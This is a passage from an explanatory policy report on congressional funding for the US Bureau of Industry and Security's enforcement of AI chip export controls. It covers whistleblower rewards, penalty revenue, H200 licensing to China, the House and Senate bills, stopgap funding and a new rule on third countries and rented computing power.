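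The House Appropriations Committee was a little more specific about staff, setting aside $2 million for officers in Taiwan and Finland. It also repeated its earlier instruction to cancel all licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC. Although it wanted to pay for many more enforcers, it urged caution about any new limits on AI exports to allies, and ended with the same sentence as the Senate committee about promoting American innovations abroad.

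Negotiators usually leave committee instructions in place unless their own explanatory statement changes them, so the final agreement could still alter these assignments.

### Rewards for reporting smugglers

The whistleblower item began as an amendment that the Senate committee adopted on 10 July 2025. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, sponsored it. According to Export Compliance Daily, it resembles the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rounds had introduced in April.

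The amendment encouraged BIS to create a programme to pay people who voluntarily provide original information about export violations. It also directed the Commerce Department to report on whether BIS could make such payments, who would qualify, and what the programme would cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee wanted BIS to protect informants' identities and to pay them only after their information had led to successful enforcement.

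Rounds's bill would go further and create the programme by law. It follows the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to Grunewald and Fist, an average of about $5 million each. At the same rates, an employee whose tip led to the maximum $200 million fine for a $100 million illegal sale would receive $20 million to $60 million.

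BIS can already pay informers from its appropriation, but it could hardly afford rewards of that size. Even the $20 million payment would take 8.5% of its 2026 budget. Under Rounds's bill, the money would come from a new fund that collects export penalties, so rewards would not reduce the money available for agents' salaries. The fund would also pay for reviewing and investigating tips.

Grunewald and Fist argue that foreigners should also qualify for rewards, since most violations probably happen abroad. Their tips would help BIS in places where it has few officers. But a tip about a shell company in Malaysia earns no reward if BIS cannot collect a fine from anyone, so the incentive is probably strongest when an American company or a large manufacturer is involved.

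A reward programme would also need more investigators. Grunewald and Fist warn that slow responses have made other whistleblower programmes less effective, and BIS agents already had at least 23 cases each. They suggest paying rewards only for violations worth at least $1 million, so that minor reports don't overwhelm the bureau.

The January 2026 law kept the existing permission to pay informers but did not create the proposed fund. If negotiators left the Senate committee's instruction unchanged, the Commerce Department's report was due on 23 May 2026. It is unclear whether the department delivered it or BIS has taken any other step towards a programme.

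## The fiscal 2027 request to nearly double the budget

For fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise the BIS budget from $235 million to $450 million. The House committee backed the full amount, and the Senate committee's draft bill, released on 12 November 2026, would provide $414 million. Neither bill has become law, and BIS is still funded at its 2026 level. The administration has also begun licensing sales of some advanced chips to China, and members of both parties have questioned whether that policy fits with the request.

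### What the extra $215 million would buy

The request would bring BIS to 1,077 positions, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It includes 290 more export enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* also lists 23 support specialists and puts the cost of the agents and specialists at nearly $152 million, or about $486,000 per position.

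The agents, specialists and case staff total 370. That matches the increase Kessler described to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, from 299 enforcement positions to 669. Kessler also wanted to increase enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65, so those 40 posts must be among the 370.

In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, about 400 more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers stationed abroad did 88% of them. If there were about 12 officers that year, each averaged roughly 135 checks. At that pace, 40 more officers could add over 5,000 checks a year, although some of the new officials may have other duties.

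The enforcement unit would receive $179 million of the increase. Another $20 million would go to tariff investigations, and $11.7 million would pay for the engineers. The request would add one engineer for about every eight new agents. In 2025 BIS had one for roughly every five investigators, so technical reviews could become a bottleneck.

### Whether fines repay the cost

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told House appropriators in April 2026 that the new agents would pay for themselves, because fining companies brings in "way, way more revenue". The figures in the BIS report support this for 2025 but not for 2024.

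| Period | Civil penalties | Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2024 | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| Fiscal 2025 | $108 million | $171 million | $279 million |
| Calendar 2025 | $108 million | $216 million | $324 million |

The enforcement unit cost about $86 million in fiscal 2024 and $87 million in fiscal 2025. Its cases produced roughly 19 cents for every dollar spent in the first year and $3.20 in the second.

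A few companies account for much of the difference. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, owed $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for fiscal 2025. Cadence also pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, so its share of the overall total was probably larger. Early in fiscal 2026, one settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials made up $252 million of about $258 million in penalties. That settlement alone is enough to explain why Kessler could tell Congress in July that administrative penalties had already doubled from 2025.

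Both are large American companies that can afford to pay. Smugglers' shell companies may leave nothing to collect, so agents working on chip smuggling would probably bring in less than the average. Each new agent or specialist would need to bring in about $486,000 a year to cover their cost. BIS's penalties and forfeitures came to about $107,000 for each of its roughly 150 investigators in 2024 and $2.2 million each in 2025.

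BIS doesn't keep this money even in a good year, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would not change that. Most criminal fines go into the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for compensation and services for victims. In its 2027 explanatory statement, the committee directs the Justice Department to keep reminding its lawyers that the fund can receive fines and penalties. Lutnick's claim can therefore be true of the government as a whole, but Congress still has to fund the agents' salaries within the CJS bill.

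Higher maximum fines would improve the return. David Peters, who runs the enforcement unit, told Congress in February that the current maximum was too low to deter violations, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* (2026). He compared the basic limit of $374,000 with the limit for military exports, which is up to $1.2 million per violation. But revenue from fines is an awkward measure of success, because agents who deterred more violations would have fewer companies to fine.

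The new agents would not all work on chips either. The first convictions that BIS lists for fiscal 2025 involve firearms and drones sent to Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela, a machine tool for Russia and a stolen-vehicle ring.

### Kessler's case and the H200 sales

On 22 April 2026 Brad Carson, president of the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged the leaders of both Appropriations Committees to fund the increase in full (*FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter*, 2026). He argued that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of chips into China, and that BIS needed more officers and better technology. Kessler's testimony listed no separate sum for technology, although BIS had estimated in 2024 that fixing its systems would cost $100 million.

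At the House hearing on 14 July, Kessler based his case mainly on workload, as BIS had in its 2026 request. He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The request would give it about 2.2 times as many positions and 2.5 times the budget.

Kessler also pointed to the biggest chip smuggling case so far. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, the servers were worth about 20 times the enforcement unit's 2026 budget.

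Members of both parties were more interested in the administration's policy. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, pressed Kessler on BIS guidance of 31 May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep smuggled chips from Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation, according to the political news service Legis1. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to using export controls as leverage in trade talks. Members also questioned Kessler about slow licensing and the lack of additions to the Entity List since October 2025.

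The hearing also covered the H200, an Nvidia chip that the administration now allows some Chinese customers to buy under licence. In April, Lutnick had told Senate appropriators that none had yet been sold to China. Kessler confirmed at the hearing that shipments had begun, but described the quantity as very small. BIS had already approved about $10 billion in licences.

Those licences are the strongest reason to doubt that more agents would do much to limit China's supply of computing power. At about $50,000 each, the price of the older H100s in the Malaysian smuggling case, $10 billion would buy 200,000 chips, and legal buyers would probably pay less per chip. Epoch AI estimated that 280,000 chips in total were diverted to China in 2025. If companies use most of the approved licences, legal sales could rival smuggling.

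BIS rejects the charge that its licensing is permissive. It reported granting 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. These figures address the earlier complaints about Huawei and SMIC, but not the criticism of the H200 sales, because they exclude licences for Chinese buyers that are not on the list.

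Kessler also disputed the idea that BIS should be judged by how many rules it writes. "I do not think that more regulation equates to more national security," he told the committee, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *Red Flags Rising*. He has a point, because smugglers can replace a listed company with a new shell company, which somebody then has to investigate. But adding a company to the Entity List costs little compared with hiring agents, and part of investigators' work is wasted if they identify a Chinese buyer and the government declines to list it for diplomatic reasons.

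BIS needs agents even if it licenses chip sales generously. The administration has not allowed sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so buyers who want them still have a reason to smuggle. BIS would also have to inspect licensed sales to know whether the chips stay with the approved customer. The case for agents is weakest if Huizenga was right about the May guidance, because smugglers' customers would then face less risk once the chips arrived.

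### Less help for exporters

The law firm Sheppard Mullin, which advises exporters, raised a different objection in *More Guards, No Guides*: nothing in the bureau's statement on the request would build up licensing, outreach or guidance. Kessler's figures largely support this. The only increases he listed for the licensing side were for engineers who support enforcement and staff who work on tariffs.

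The Commerce Department was also engaging less with industry as it put more emphasis on enforcement, according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), which CSIS published in November. Two months earlier, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) had linked rising fines with a slowdown in government training. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) likewise describes less public engagement, as well as slower licensing, amid significant staff turnover and a long government shutdown.

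Law firms earn money from exporters' confusion, but they also hear about it first. BIS has some contrary evidence. In fiscal 2025 it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries, 15% more than the year before, which could mean that it was helping more people or that exporters had fewer other ways to learn the rules. It took an average of 62 days to process a licence application in 2025, about the same as in 2024, despite a 43-day shutdown. But it processed only about 30,500 applications, around a fifth fewer than in fiscal 2023.

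Guidance for companies matters for enforcement because those that misunderstand the rules take up investigators' time. It could prevent some accidental violations and teach honest sellers to recognise a suspicious order, though it would not stop a deliberate smuggler. In June 2026 Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the BIS License Administration Enhancement Act, which would increase the bureau's funding and reform how it works, according to ExecutiveGov.

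### The House and Senate bills

| | 2026 law | 2027 request | House bill | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | $235 million | $450 million | $450 million | $414.2 million |
| International Trade Administration | $582 million | $440 million | $440 million | $590 million |

The House figures come from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. As in 2025, the House committee wanted to expand BIS while cutting the International Trade Administration. The proposed $142 million cut is about two-thirds the size of the increase for BIS.

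The Senate draft would give BIS $414,189,000, which is 76% more than in 2026 and about $36 million less than the request. The draft includes more than four-fifths of the requested increase, up from less than a fifth in the Senate committee's proposal a year earlier. If negotiators again settle between the two committees' figures, BIS will receive at least $414 million.

The Senate's increase of $179.2 million nearly matches the $179 million the administration wanted for the enforcement unit. This suggests that the drafters accepted the enforcement expansion in full and left out the extra money for tariff investigations and engineers. But the bill text sets no minimum for enforcement, so BIS could divide the money differently.

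*Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the bill by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, describes the money as protecting "valuable, advanced technologies from foreign adversaries". The introduction to the explanatory statement also groups BIS with the trade agencies whose funding is meant to promote economic growth.

The Senate Appropriations Committee had not voted on the bill when it posted the text. It labelled the text a draft "in preparation for markup", the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it. The $414 million is therefore less settled than the July 2025 figure of $211 million, which the committee had approved.

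### Hiring under the stopgap

The Senate passed the current stopgap by 90 votes to 6 in August, according to CBS News' *Senate approves bill to fund government into December* (2026). It funds BIS at an annual rate of $235 million, or just under $20 million a month, until 11 December. The Senate's version included some exceptions that the White House had asked for, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026), but it is unclear whether any apply to BIS. Without an exception, BIS can fill vacancies and positions that its 2026 budget already covers, but it cannot start hiring the 290 new agents.

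Another stopgap looks likely. Senator Mike Rounds said in November that colleagues were discussing one lasting until February or March, according to Trapnell. The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March. The White House also sent Congress a list of requested additions, including money for missile defence and fighting wildfires.

Under a stopgap until 31 March, BIS would have about $117 million for the first half of the fiscal year. If Congress then passed the Senate's figure, BIS would have nearly $300 million for the second half. It would struggle to spend that much on staff, because recruiting and training criminal investigators takes months. The Senate draft lets BIS keep $94 million beyond the end of the fiscal year. That is the same amount as in 2026, but it is 23% of the budget, down from 40%. BIS would have to commit the other $320 million by 30 September 2027.

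It is also unclear how many people BIS has hired with its 2026 increase. Kessler's 299 enforcement positions are posts the budget supports, and some may be vacant. BIS described a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026. The clearest sign of growth is overseas, where the number of officials roughly doubled between the 2026 request and July 2026, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs.

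### Five more countries and rented chips

On 16 November 2026, four days after the Senate committee released its draft, BIS issued a rule that will add to its workload. The rule tightens controls on advanced chips for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026) to stop chips from reaching China through third countries (Gonzalez, *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*, 2026).

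The rule also covers renting access to chips. Since 2009 BIS had taken the view that selling access to computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could use banned chips in a foreign data centre without anyone shipping them to China. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule requires a seller to get a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles.

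Each licence application will need a review, and some will need a visit before BIS decides. In fiscal 2025 BIS carried out only 54 checks before granting licences, compared with 1,786 after shipment. Rented computing is also harder to inspect, because an officer can count the servers in a data centre in Johor but has to examine contracts, ownership records and perhaps usage logs to find out who is using them. The administration drew up its budget request more than six months before the rule, and the increases Kessler described did not include more staff for ordinary licensing.

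Chips belonging to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company on Epoch AI's list, allegedly went to China, but this has not been established. Under the old policy, a cloud company could generally rent computing power to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed where they were, so investigators would have needed evidence that the hardware had moved. For new chip sales above the threshold, investigators can now also ask whether the seller knew who would be using the chips.

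The rule takes effect when the government publishes it in the Federal Register, though some companies have 90 days to comply with parts of it. If Congress extends the stopgap until March, BIS will probably have to begin enforcing the rule with funding at the 2026 level.
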